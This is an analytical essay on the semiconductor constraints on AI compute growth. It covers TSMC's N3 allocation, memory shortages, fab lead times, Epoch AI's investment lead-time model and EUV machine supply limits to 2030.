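SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells data on fabs, AI chips and memory, which a shortage makes more valuable. That doesn't make its estimates wrong, and its figures for TSMC's N3 shipments in 2025 were only slightly lower than Epoch AI's in each quarter. This comparison supports its estimate of the total number of wafers, but it isn't evidence about who received them.

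TSMC's accounts allow a partial check. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, N3's share of the company's wafer revenue rose from 23 to 33 per cent, while N5's fell from 37 to 28 per cent and the 7-nanometre family's from 14 to 10 per cent. The new 2-nanometre process brought in 8 per cent in the 2026 quarter. The 2025 figures come from TSMC (2025) and the 2026 figures from The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). Total revenue rose 41 per cent in dollars over the year. If wafer revenue grew at the same rate, revenue from N3 doubled, while revenue from N5 rose about 7 per cent and revenue from 7-nanometre barely changed. Higher prices may explain some of the N3 increase, but N3 clearly accounted for most of the growth.

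TSMC's revenue by type of product supports the same conclusion. High-performance computing supplied 68 per cent of revenue in that quarter and smartphones 21 per cent (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*), compared with 57 and 30 per cent a year earlier (Zacks, 2025). In dollars, revenue from high-performance computing grew by about 68 per cent and accounted for nearly all of TSMC's growth.

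That fits an AI share of about 60 per cent on N3 but does not establish it, because high-performance computing includes more than AI and these figures don't show how much of N3 went to each type of customer. The forecast of 86 per cent for 2027 is even more speculative, because it depends on phone makers moving to the 2-nanometre process on schedule and on how much N3 capacity TSMC adds.

TSMC's smartphone revenue was almost exactly the same in dollars as a year earlier, at a little under $10 billion. So far, AI seems to have taken most of the new capacity without causing TSMC's phone business to collapse. TSMC may still have made fewer phone wafers, since phone makers were moving to the more expensive 2-nanometre process.

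In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that advanced capacity was about three times short of what major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (2025). That figure may overstate the shortage, because customers who expect one have reason to ask for more than they need. Almost a year later, TSMC's management still put AI demand far above supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

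TSMC's actions are stronger evidence. In its October 2026 earnings call (transcribed in 张 2026, *台积电法说会*), Wei said that the company normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. It is now making an exception for N3, with several new fabs due to start production from 2027, and is also converting N5 equipment to support N3. TSMC would be unlikely to spend money on this if it had spare N3 lines.

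### Moving capacity from phones and PCs

TSMC decides months in advance how to divide its output, using customers' forecasts and firm orders, rather than shifting capacity from phones to AI chips through an open auction. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel says that Nvidia secured so much of N3 because it placed large orders, some of them non-cancellable, earlier than Google and Amazon did. When Google later asked for more, he says, TSMC offered perhaps 5 to 10 per cent extra for 2026.

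AI chip designers can easily outbid phone makers for wafers because their margins are much larger. In the example above, the logic wafers for a B300 cost about $900 per chip, and the finished chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. If TSMC doubled its wafer price, Nvidia's cost per chip would rise by about $900, a small fraction of the selling price.

However, TSMC does not allocate capacity on price alone. Patel says it prefers to give capacity to ordinary processors because it expects that business to grow more steadily. He says it would rather make Amazon's Graviton processors than Amazon's Trainium AI chips, although both use N3. TSMC uses its fabs for decades, so it has good reason not to depend entirely on one booming market. This makes it less likely that AI will ever take every wafer.

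Phone makers can free capacity in two ways. They can move their next chips to a newer process, as Apple is doing with the 2-nanometre process, which frees its old capacity on N3. They may also sell fewer phones, because AI's demand for memory has made phones more expensive to build, and cancel some of their chip orders. TSMC could then use those wafers for AI.

Phone makers had booked about 437,000 N3 wafers for 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimated that if a quarter of those went to AI, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. Shifting 5 per cent would add only about 100,000 Rubins or 300,000 TPUs.

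That works out at 6 or 7 Rubins per wafer, far fewer than the 19 B300s in the earlier example, probably in part because each Rubin also needs a share of the N3 wafers used for processors and network chips. Patel estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 N3 wafers. At that rate, a quarter of the phone wafers would supply 2 gigawatts, about as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Patel expected the United States alone to add 20 gigawatts in 2026. The shift would therefore be valuable to a single developer but add less than a tenth to the world total.

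Switching N3 wafers from phones to AI would supply at most about 8 gigawatts, not counting wafers for PCs. SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI will take most of those phone wafers by 2027.

The reserve may also become available more slowly than falling phone sales suggest. In March, Patel forecast that global smartphone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion to about 800 million in 2026, and perhaps to 500 to 600 million in 2027. He expected most of the fall to come from cheap and mid-range phones, where memory makes up more of the cost. N3 chips go mainly into expensive phones, whose buyers are more willing to pay extra. TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026.

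### The memory shortage

Wafers freed from phone chip production are useful only if there is enough memory to go with them. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which manufacturers also use to build HBM. A quarter of the phone wafers would yield 2 gigawatts of chips, which would need about 340,000 DRAM wafers.

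HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of storage, according to Chiam and colleagues, and nearly four times as much with the HBM4 generation that arrived in 2026. This is partly because the vertical connections through the stack and a much wider interface take up space on each memory die. Stacking also wastes good memory, because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If a stack has 12 layers and each layer has a 98 per cent chance of joining correctly, only about 78 per cent of stacks work.

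Chip designers accept this because HBM is much faster than ordinary DRAM, which would leave the chip's logic idle most of the time. A single HBM4 stack can deliver about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of the chip's edge would deliver at most about 0.13, according to Patel, or roughly a twentieth as much.

That limits another possible source of slack, building AI chips with ordinary DRAM. The same wafers would then hold three or four times as much memory, and an AI agent that works overnight might not need to be fast. Patel responds that customers don't want slow models. He thinks Anthropic could already charge a quarter or a fifth as much for its best model by running it at half the speed, but doesn't because the most valuable work is also urgent. If compute becomes scarce enough, though, prices could rise until some customers prefer to wait.

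Epoch AI finds that AI takes 90 per cent of HBM, but this overstates how close AI is to exhausting the supply of memory. Manufacturers developed HBM for the kind of chips AI uses, so AI will take most of it however much they make. The capacity AI could still take over is in ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 per cent of the world's demand for DRAM, measured by storage. If HBM needs three times the wafer area per gigabyte, it takes a little under a quarter of DRAM wafers. AI also uses ordinary DRAM. Each processor in a Rubin server has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation. But a large part of DRAM production still goes into phones, PCs and other servers.

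Moving that production is difficult, partly because of the three-to-one ratio. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if sales of consumer devices fell by a quarter, this would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80 per cent of the year's HBM demand. Made into HBM, the same wafers would meet only 20 to 27 per cent of that demand. They expected sales to fall by only 10 to 15 per cent, and thought that memory makers had already allowed for this in their plans.

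Manufacturers also now have less financial reason to move wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. HBM used to be much more profitable, but as manufacturers switched to it, ordinary memory became scarce, and its price rose until it was about as profitable as HBM or more so. Manufacturers will therefore want higher HBM prices before they devote more wafers to it. Chiam and colleagues expected this to show up mainly in contracts for 2027.

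Consumers are already paying for the shortage. Patel says that a gigabyte of phone memory used to cost $3 to $4 and cost about $12 by March 2026. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes, so its memory would cost Apple about $100 more. Memory makers have profited greatly. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reported that Samsung forecast in October that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780 per cent higher than a year earlier.

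The shortage will probably last until at least late 2027. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new fabs for several years, and Patel does not expect new ones to add much before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime they are increasing output at existing sites, and Micron has bought a fab in Taiwan that made older kinds of chip. Demand will also keep rising. SemiAnalysis expects a later version of Rubin to have about four times as much HBM as the first.

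Packaging limited the output of AI chips in early 2025, but by 2026 the main limits were logic wafers and memory. Chiam and colleagues describe packaging as tight but easing, because TSMC can send some of the work to other companies and Intel offers an alternative process. They add that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its supply of N3 wafers can fill.

### Older 7-nanometre lines

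If N3 and N5 fill up, AI companies could turn to older processes, which make up most of TSMC's output. TSMC shipped about 15 million wafers in 2025, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), and less than a quarter of those were from the 3- and 5-nanometre families. The obvious candidate is the 7-nanometre family, which Nvidia used for the A100, its main AI chip before the H100.

Patel's interviewer made the case for using older production lines for AI chips. The A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. An early Blackwell chip performs a little over three times as many, but some of that gain comes from better design, which engineers could copy on an older process. He suggested that if a 7-nanometre wafer provides half as much computing as a newer one, the old lines could add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

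That total is hard to reach. Suppose 7-nanometre lines make 150,000 wafers a month, roughly the number he had in mind, and each is worth half an N3 wafer. At 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, a year's output would equal about 16 gigawatts of Rubin chips. That is still a lot of computing, but it would require every 7-nanometre wafer. Revenue from these lines held steady over the past year, so other customers are evidently still using them.

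Patel replies that an older process fits less computing on each chip, so an AI model needs more chips to run and more of its data has to move between them, which is slower than moving within one. A large model already has to be spread over many chips because it does not fit on one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 160 for one of its models. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between chips in the same rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of a terabyte a second.

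He illustrates the drawback by comparing Hopper with Blackwell. Blackwell is nominally two or three times as fast, but he says it does about 20 times as much work when both serve the same large models at 100 tokens a second.

That comparison shows how much communication matters, but it is weaker evidence about 7-nanometre chips than it seems. Hopper and Blackwell are made on processes from the same 5-nanometre family, so nearly all of the difference must come from chip design, packaging and networking. Engineers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometre chip. Huawei has already put two older-process dies in one package to reduce the problem. Patel accepts that some improvements would carry over and others would not, and he thinks the industry might eventually use 7-nanometre lines if compute becomes valuable enough.

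Memory is the more immediate obstacle to making AI chips on older production lines. A 7-nanometre AI chip would still need HBM and advanced packaging, and it would probably take more of these packages to match the computing power of a given number of N3 ones. While HBM is scarce, designers would do better to attach each stack to the fastest logic available. Older lines would become more attractive if memory supply recovered before logic supply.

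Older production lines can also help without making AI chips themselves. TSMC says it is shifting capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, and Chiam and colleagues report that the company has moved some steps in making N3 wafers to other fabs. When an older line takes over some of this work, it frees capacity on N3, so a small part of the older lines' spare capacity is already in use.

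## How long it takes to build new chip capacity

Manufacturers can keep increasing the supply of AI chips for a while longer by using wafers now meant for phones and converting older lines, but after that any large increase in leading-edge output requires new fabs. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, chief executive C. C. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring to full output. A fab that TSMC decides on today would therefore reach full output in three to five years.

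### From an empty site to full output

A chip company needs land and permits before it can build. By January 2026, TSMC had started building its third fab in Arizona, was applying for permits for a fourth, and had just bought a second large plot nearby (TSMC 2026). Permits can take years in the United States. Reviews under the main federal environmental law took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI, though it expects them to be less of an obstacle now.

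The next step is to construct the building and its clean room, the filtered-air hall that holds the machines. American fabs took about 2.5 years to build on average between 2010 and 2020, and Epoch AI gives about 3 years for TSMC's in Arizona.

Chipmakers must also wait for their machines, which the industry calls tools. Epoch AI puts the wait for ASML's equipment at 12 to 18 months. An EUV machine then needs many more months of work on site because, as Patel describes, ASML assembles it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it on many planes and reassembles it at the fab.

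Engineers then have to qualify the line, running test wafers until the chips reliably meet their specifications. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by January 2026. That October it was still installing tools, and it planned to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Fitting out and qualifying that fab will therefore take at least 18 months after construction.

A new manufacturing process takes even longer. On TSMC's July earnings call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that it now takes five to seven years in total to develop a process such as A14 (the generation after N2), build the capacity and ramp it up. TSMC plans trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

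A fab can begin volume production before it is full. TSMC began making N2 chips in volume in the last quarter of 2025. The chips made up no measurable share of its wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 3 per cent in the second and 8 per cent in the third. 聯合新聞網 reported that TSMC called this a steep ramp and expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

During the ramp, engineers add tools and raise the yield, the proportion of dies that work. If a fab went from 10,000 wafers a month with half the dies working to 30,000 with 80 per cent working, it would make three times as many wafers but 4.8 times as many good dies. Estimates of lead time can differ by a year or more depending on whether they cover the time to the first chips or to full output. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates end somewhere between those two points.

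| Stage | Time | What can overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Often years in the United States | Can start before investors commit money |
| Building and clean room | 2 to 3 years | Tools can be on order at the same time |
| Tool order to delivery | 12 to 18 months | Can run alongside construction |
| Installation and qualification | At least 18 months at Arizona's second fab | Needs a finished clean room |
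| Ramp to full output | 1 to 2 years | Can start on the first tools while crews install the rest |

Construction time depends heavily on how much the stages overlap. Suppose permits take 1 year, the building 2.5, tool delivery 1.25, installation and qualification 1.5, and the ramp 1.5. If each stage waits for the one before, full output comes after 7.75 years. If the company gets its permits before it commits to the project and times its orders so the tools arrive when the clean room is ready, the total falls to 5.5 years. Starting production on the first tools while crews install the others might save another six months to a year. That would bring the total close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4 to 5 years for a new leading-edge fab.

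Saving this time costs money. A company that orders tools early has to pay for them before it has anywhere to put them and before it knows whether demand will last.

A company that already has clean-room space can skip the slowest stage. Epoch AI estimates that adding modern equipment to an existing fab takes about two years, most of it spent waiting for the tools. TSMC is closing two old fabs that process smaller wafers and will use the space to support leading-edge production. Converting N5 tools to N3 also requires no new building, but each converted tool reduces N5 capacity.

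### Fab projects and their dates

TSMC's recent projects show how far these dates can move.

| Fab | Start of volume production, earlier plan | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | | Late 2024 (actual) |
| Arizona, second (N3) | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | Later than 2028 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second (N3) | 2029 | 2028 |
| Tainan, Taiwan, new N3 fab | | First half of 2027 |
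| Tainan, additional N3 fab | | First half of 2028 |

The second Arizona fab is a good test of how much a determined company can speed up a new fab. TSMC has very strong demand, plenty of cash and help from American federal, state and city governments. In January 2026 it said it had brought volume production forward to the second half of 2027, and by October it had narrowed that to the third quarter, as 张 reported. The October change saved three months at most, because the building was already complete and only installing and testing tools remained.

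The expected opening date of TSMC's second fab at Kumamoto moved later, then earlier. In November 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that the fab was delayed until 2029. Two months later, TSMC said that construction had begun but that the fab's process and schedule would depend on customers and the market. In April 2026, TSMC chose the N3 process and set volume production for 2028. By TSMC's account, the date depended on demand as well as on construction.

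TSMC announced the new N3 fab in Tainan in April 2026, at most 14 months before its planned start of production, and the additional fab there in October 2026, at most 20 months before. Both intervals are shorter than the two to three years that Wei says it takes to build a fab, so TSMC had probably begun the work, or had part of the buildings ready, before it told investors. Measuring lead time from the announcement would therefore make fabs look much quicker to build than they are.

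Memory makers face a similar wait, and Patel expects their new fabs to add little supply before late 2027 or 2028. If a memory fab takes as long as a logic fab, one approved at the start of 2026 would begin production in 2028 or early 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Making more HBM will also require more logic capacity, because TSMC uses N3 to make the base die, or bottom layer, of some HBM stacks.

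### How much TSMC plans to build

TSMC was slow to raise its capital spending in response to the AI boom. Its totals for the past three and five years imply that it spent about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, before most of the demand for AI chips appeared. Spending fell to about $30 billion in each of 2023 and 2024, then rose to $40.9 billion in 2025. TSMC first planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and in July it raised this to $60 billion to $64 billion.

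A fab takes years to build, so most of the money TSMC added to its budget in 2025 and 2026 cannot increase wafer output before 2027 or 2028. TSMC mostly funded the fabs that supplied AI chips in 2025 from budgets it set before or soon after ChatGPT's release. This delay explains much of the present wafer shortage, whatever made TSMC cautious.

The company repeated its 2026 budget in October. It had spent $40.64 billion in the first nine months, according to Market Business News, so it would have to spend $19 billion to $23 billion in the last quarter to meet that budget. That is 40 to 70 per cent more than the $13.84 billion it spent in the third quarter. It may manage this if many tools arrive at once, but some of the spending could slip into 2027.

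Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC expects to spend more on capital investment from 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. TSMC has not given a figure for 2027, but Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion, UBS forecasts $90 billion, and the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion.

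Capacity grows more slowly than spending. TSMC says that the equipment and buildings needed to produce a thousand wafers a month cost substantially more for N2 than for N3, and will cost even more for A14. Between 70 and 80 per cent of its 2026 budget goes to advanced processes, and another 10 to 20 per cent goes to packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

TSMC plans 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. The total of 18 or 19 is closer to the figure of about 20 in Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) than to the nearly 25 projects that 张 quotes Wei as mentioning. The figures may differ only because of what is counted as a project. Some of the fabs will package chips rather than make wafers.

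The company has promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its total commitment there to $265 billion. Wei told analysts that the new money would probably pay for four or more fabs, including packaging. When asked for a timetable, he said it would depend on the market. The promise gives TSMC room to expand, but it is weak evidence of how many wafers the company will make in any particular year.

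Wei is careful partly because he doesn't simply accept customers' forecasts. He told analysts in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that their forecasts were not accurate when taken together. TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centres, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

### Elon Musk's Terafab

Elon Musk has proposed a much larger fab, called Terafab, which 聯合新聞網 describes as a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX. Patel says Musk wants to make a million wafers a month on one process, which no company does now. TSMC's N3 lines made about 400,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or about 133,000 a month.

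If those million wafers a month were similar to N3 and all went into AI chips, they would supply about 220 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, at Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. That is about 11 times what he expected the United States to add in 2026. The chips would also need some 37 million DRAM wafers a year, so Terafab could not solve the shortage by making only logic chips.

When an analyst asked about Terafab in April, Wei answered that there were no shortcuts and repeated his figures for building and ramping a fab. Even at TSMC's pace, a fab begun at the end of 2026 would not reach full output until between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. A newcomer would also have to develop a leading-edge process or get one from a company that has it, and chip designers would have to adapt their chips to that process. TSMC says its customers now start working with it at least two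 to three years ahead.

In October, Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. He was open to different arrangements but insisted that TSMC operate the fab. TSMC had also sent a team to Texas to study the state as a site for its own expansion. A deal could give Terafab an experienced operator and a working process, which are probably the hardest things for it to acquire. As of October there was no agreement, and Wei still described the partner as a customer planning to build a fab.

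### Why the bottleneck keeps moving

Other parts of the supply chain can usually expand much faster than fabs. Patel says that a fab takes two to three years to build and a data centre takes less than one, and that Amazon has built some data centres in as little as eight months. Epoch AI gives more cautious lead times, along with the amount one AI company would have to invest in compute before each constraint mattered.

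| What a developer has to wait for | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

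Large power plants and data centres can take much longer to build than the table shows. American power plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have historically taken 2 to 6 years to build, and Meta's Hyperion data centre, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of 4 to 5 years. Epoch AI chose the low end because companies can build these data centres in phases and because strong demand may remove some of the usual obstacles to building power plants.

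Packaging was the main bottleneck in about 2023 and 2024, and TSMC responded by adding packaging lines. In 2025 the bottleneck was power and data centres, so companies put up more buildings and installed their own gas turbines. The industry could fix these shortages fairly quickly, and fabs could meanwhile switch wafers from phones and PCs to AI. Once there were fewer of those wafers left to switch, wafers and memory became the main limits, and making more of either requires new fabs.

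This explains the general direction, but the bottleneck can also move back to packaging. SemiAnalysis judged in March 2026 that packaging was easing, but in July Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing technology, Intel's EMIB-T, because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers.

Larger chip packages help explain why a shortage can return after TSMC has expanded. TSMC now makes packages about 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it plans to offer packages 14 times that printable area in 2028. Based on area alone, a 300-millimetre packaging wafer holds about 15 packages of the present size and no more than 5 of the larger size. TSMC would need at least two and a half times as much packaging capacity to make the same number of packages, although each would contain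 more logic and memory. To contain the cost, TSMC is developing a method that uses panels instead of round wafers, but production is a couple of years away.

Packaging can therefore still limit chip supply in a particular year. It is less likely to do so for many years in a row, because TSMC can add packaging lines faster than it can build wafer fabs.

### Epoch AI's lead-time model

Epoch AI uses these lead times to argue that investment in compute will slow down. In its table, the lead time rises from zero for the smallest investment, $30 million, to about 4.5 years for the largest, $300 billion. Investment grows tenfold four times over that range, so each tenfold increase adds a little over one year on average, which Epoch AI rounds to one year.

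It then considers OpenAI, which in mid-2025 probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth, 67 times as much, in about 5.3 years (ln 67 ÷ ln 2.2), or late 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI moves this to about 2035.

Growing 67-fold takes 1.8 tenfold steps, each of which adds a year to the lead time, so longer lead times account for only 1.8 years of the five-year delay. The rest comes from the assumption that investors expand in stages, waiting for the results of one before they pay for the next. Each stage takes longer than the one before, and the delays add up.

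Epoch AI describes this accumulation in words. A simple formula gives nearly the same result:

total years = T + ½ × a × log₁₀(g) × T²

Here T is the number of years the growth would take without delays, g is the yearly growth factor, and a is the number of years that each tenfold increase adds to the lead time. Growth of 2.2-fold is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each year's worth of growth adds about four months to the lead time. The added lead time rises from zero to 1.8 years, with an average of 0.9 years. Over 5.3 years' worth of growth, the delay adds up to 4.9 years, which brings the total time to 10.2 years.

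The result depends heavily on how much lead time each step adds and on whether investors really wait:

| Assumption | When OpenAI has $1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|
| No added lead time | Late 2030 |
| 4 months per tenfold increase, investors wait | Mid-2032 |
| 1 year per tenfold increase, investors don't wait | Late 2032 |
| 8 months per tenfold increase, investors wait | Early 2034 |
| 1 year per tenfold increase, investors wait | Late 2035 |

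Epoch AI's main estimate is that the increase is a year per tenfold step, but it also considers 8 months and says the increase could be as little as 4. Even 4 months per step would delay the trillion-dollar cluster, though by less than two years.

Companies in a hurry can build data centres much faster than usual. xAI completed Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. But xAI filled it with chips from fabs that were already running, so Colossus is poor evidence about how quickly companies can build fabs. TSMC's recent efforts in Arizona have gained only months. Epoch AI also mentions government crash programmes, permits obtained before funding and, more speculatively, construction robots as ways to build faster.

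A more damaging objection is that investors may spend without waiting for proof. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely because the sums are so large and the returns so uncertain. It is much safer to increase investment tenfold and look at the results than to increase it a thousandfold and risk wasting the money. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

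So far, investors have waited less than the model assumes. In March 2026, Patel discussed forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would together spend $600 billion on capital projects that year. Much of that money was for later years. Google was paying for data centres it would open in 2027 and putting down deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. The companies were preparing the next stages before they knew how profitable the current one would be.

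OpenAI's growth has not slowed in the way the model predicts either. Its power capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and forecasters expect 5 or 6 a year later, which would be 2.6 to 3.2-fold growth. Epoch AI's trend without any delay was 2.2-fold a year, measured in dollars rather than gigawatts. Newer chips don't make a gigawatt of compute much cheaper, so the dollar value of OpenAI's compute is probably growing faster than the trend.

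The model fits chipmakers better than AI companies. TSMC waited for evidence of demand, and its capital spending stayed flat for two years after ChatGPT appeared. The table may also make the need for new fabs seem further off than it is. In the table, one developer needs new fabs once its own compute is worth $300 billion, but all developers buy from the same few fabs. The four largest buyers together planned to spend twice that amount in 2026 alone, though part of that spending was for land, buildings and power.

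The industry therefore ran short of fab capacity before any single developer reached Epoch AI's threshold. In April 2026, Wei expected supply to remain very tight through 2027. When an analyst asked in July whether TSMC would still be short of capacity at the end of 2027, he did not say when the shortage would end, but said he expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030.

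## Lithography machines and the upper limit on output by 2030

Every new leading-edge fab needs EUV machines from ASML. Patel expects that by 2028 or 2029 these machines will limit AI compute more than any other part of the supply chain. In March 2026 he estimated that in 2030 they could support about 200 gigawatts of AI hardware a year, ten times what he expected the United States to add in 2026.

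### How many machines a gigawatt needs

One gigawatt of Rubin chips requires about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from the 5-nanometre family and 170,000 DRAM wafers. An N3 wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, of which 20 need an EUV machine and the rest can be printed by older machines. The N3 wafers therefore need 1.1 million EUV passes, where a pass is one exposure of a whole wafer. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million passes.

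Most of the remaining 900,000 passes are for memory. Each DRAM wafer needs only about five, but a gigawatt takes three times as many DRAM wafers as N3 wafers, so memory accounts for about 40 per cent of all passes.

Patel assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines for each gigawatt a year

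He rounded this up to 3.5 machines per gigawatt of yearly output. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines, and he expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and gradually more each year, reaching about 100 in 2030. That would make about 700 machines by the end of the decade, enough to produce 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

This is an upper limit because it assumes every EUV machine in the world makes AI chips, leaving none for phones, PCs or ordinary servers. It also counts machines delivered during 2030 as if they had run since January. The roughly 600 machines delivered by the end of 2029 could support about 170 gigawatts.

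Any one company's plans would fit within the limit, but all of them together would exceed it. Sam Altman wants OpenAI to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year, which is about a quarter of the limit. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much, and Elon Musk wants to put 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029. These figures add up to about 256 gigawatts a year.

Higher prices are unlikely to increase the supply of EUV machines quickly. Patel estimates that the 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips each year cost about $1.2 billion, while a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. The machines also last about ten years. AI companies could therefore afford to pay far more for them, but ASML would still have to find a way to build more.

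### ASML's plans since March

ASML's production plans have become more ambitious since Patel made his estimate. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to raise that capacity by 30 per cent for 2027, and was studying another 30 per cent increase for 2028. In October, ASML (2026) said these increases would not fully meet demand in either year, so it was looking for ways to make more machines in 2028. KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* estimates that this could add perhaps a dozen machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives the number shipped in 2025 and converts the planned percentage increases into numbers of machines.

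| Year | Patel's forecast, March 2026 | ASML's shipments and plans, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 44 shipped |
| 2026 | 70 | About 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | About 85 |
| 2028 | Between 80 and 100 | About 110, possibly more |
| 2030 | A little over 100 | No figure yet |

Patel thought that ASML would barely pass 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. ASML now hopes to reach that level two years earlier. If it made 110 a year from 2028 to 2030, the world would have 730 to 780 machines, enough for about 220 gigawatts. If it made 110 in 2028 and then raised output by 30 per cent in both 2029 and 2030, the world would have about 860 machines, enough for about 250 gigawatts. Even a large increase in ASML's output raises the limit slowly, because most of the machines running in 2030 will be ones it delivered in earlier years.

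ASML has missed a target like this before. In 2022 it planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. It shipped half that number in 2025, probably more because it lacked orders than because it couldn't build the machines. Weak demand is less of a risk now, because ASML has nearly sold out for 2027, customers are asking to order for 2029 and 2030, and it requires down payments that its finance chief called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels.

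### What would raise or lower the limit

Patel's method can be written as one formula:

gigawatts a year = machines × wafers per hour × 0.9 × 8,760 × AI's share of machine time ÷ EUV passes per gigawatt

His own inputs give 207 gigawatts before rounding. The other rows change the inputs shown and keep the rest.

| Assumption for 2030 | Gigawatts of Rubin chips a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's inputs | 207 |
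| 755 machines | 223 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 276 |
| 150 wafers an hour | 414 |
| Eight passes per memory wafer instead of five | 165 |
| AI gets half the machine time | 103 |
| AI gets a quarter of the machine time | 52 |
| 755 machines, 100 wafers an hour, eight passes per memory wafer, half the machine time | 119 |

Machine speed is the most uncertain input. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure, and Tom's Hardware reports that a model due in early 2027 will reach 260. If every machine processed 230 wafers an hour, the limit would be over 600 gigawatts.

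TSMC's output suggests that Patel's figure is much closer to what fabs have achieved. At the end of 2025 TSMC was making N3 and N5 wafers at a combined rate of 3.9 million a year. Even if each needed 20 passes, the total of 78 million passes would occupy only about 130 machines at 75 wafers an hour, or 43 at 230. Memory makers, Samsung and Intel also use EUV machines, but probably not enough to keep the other 200 or more busy at the rated speed. Some of the gap must come from older, slower models and from time spent waiting for wafers. Difficult layers may also need more light, and therefore a longer exposure, than the rated speed allows for.

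Average output per machine should still rise. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said on the company's July earnings call that the 30 per cent increase in machines for 2027 would add about 45 per cent more wafer capacity, because the newer models are faster (Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Patel left such improvements out to keep his example simple. Raising the average from 75 to 100 wafers an hour by 2030 would require gains of only about 7 per cent a year and would raise the limit by a third.

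But ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts that the DRAM generations now entering mass production use more EUV layers than earlier ones, so each wafer needs more passes through the machines. Because a gigawatt needs so many memory wafers, three extra passes per wafer would cancel most of the gain from running the machines at 100 wafers an hour.

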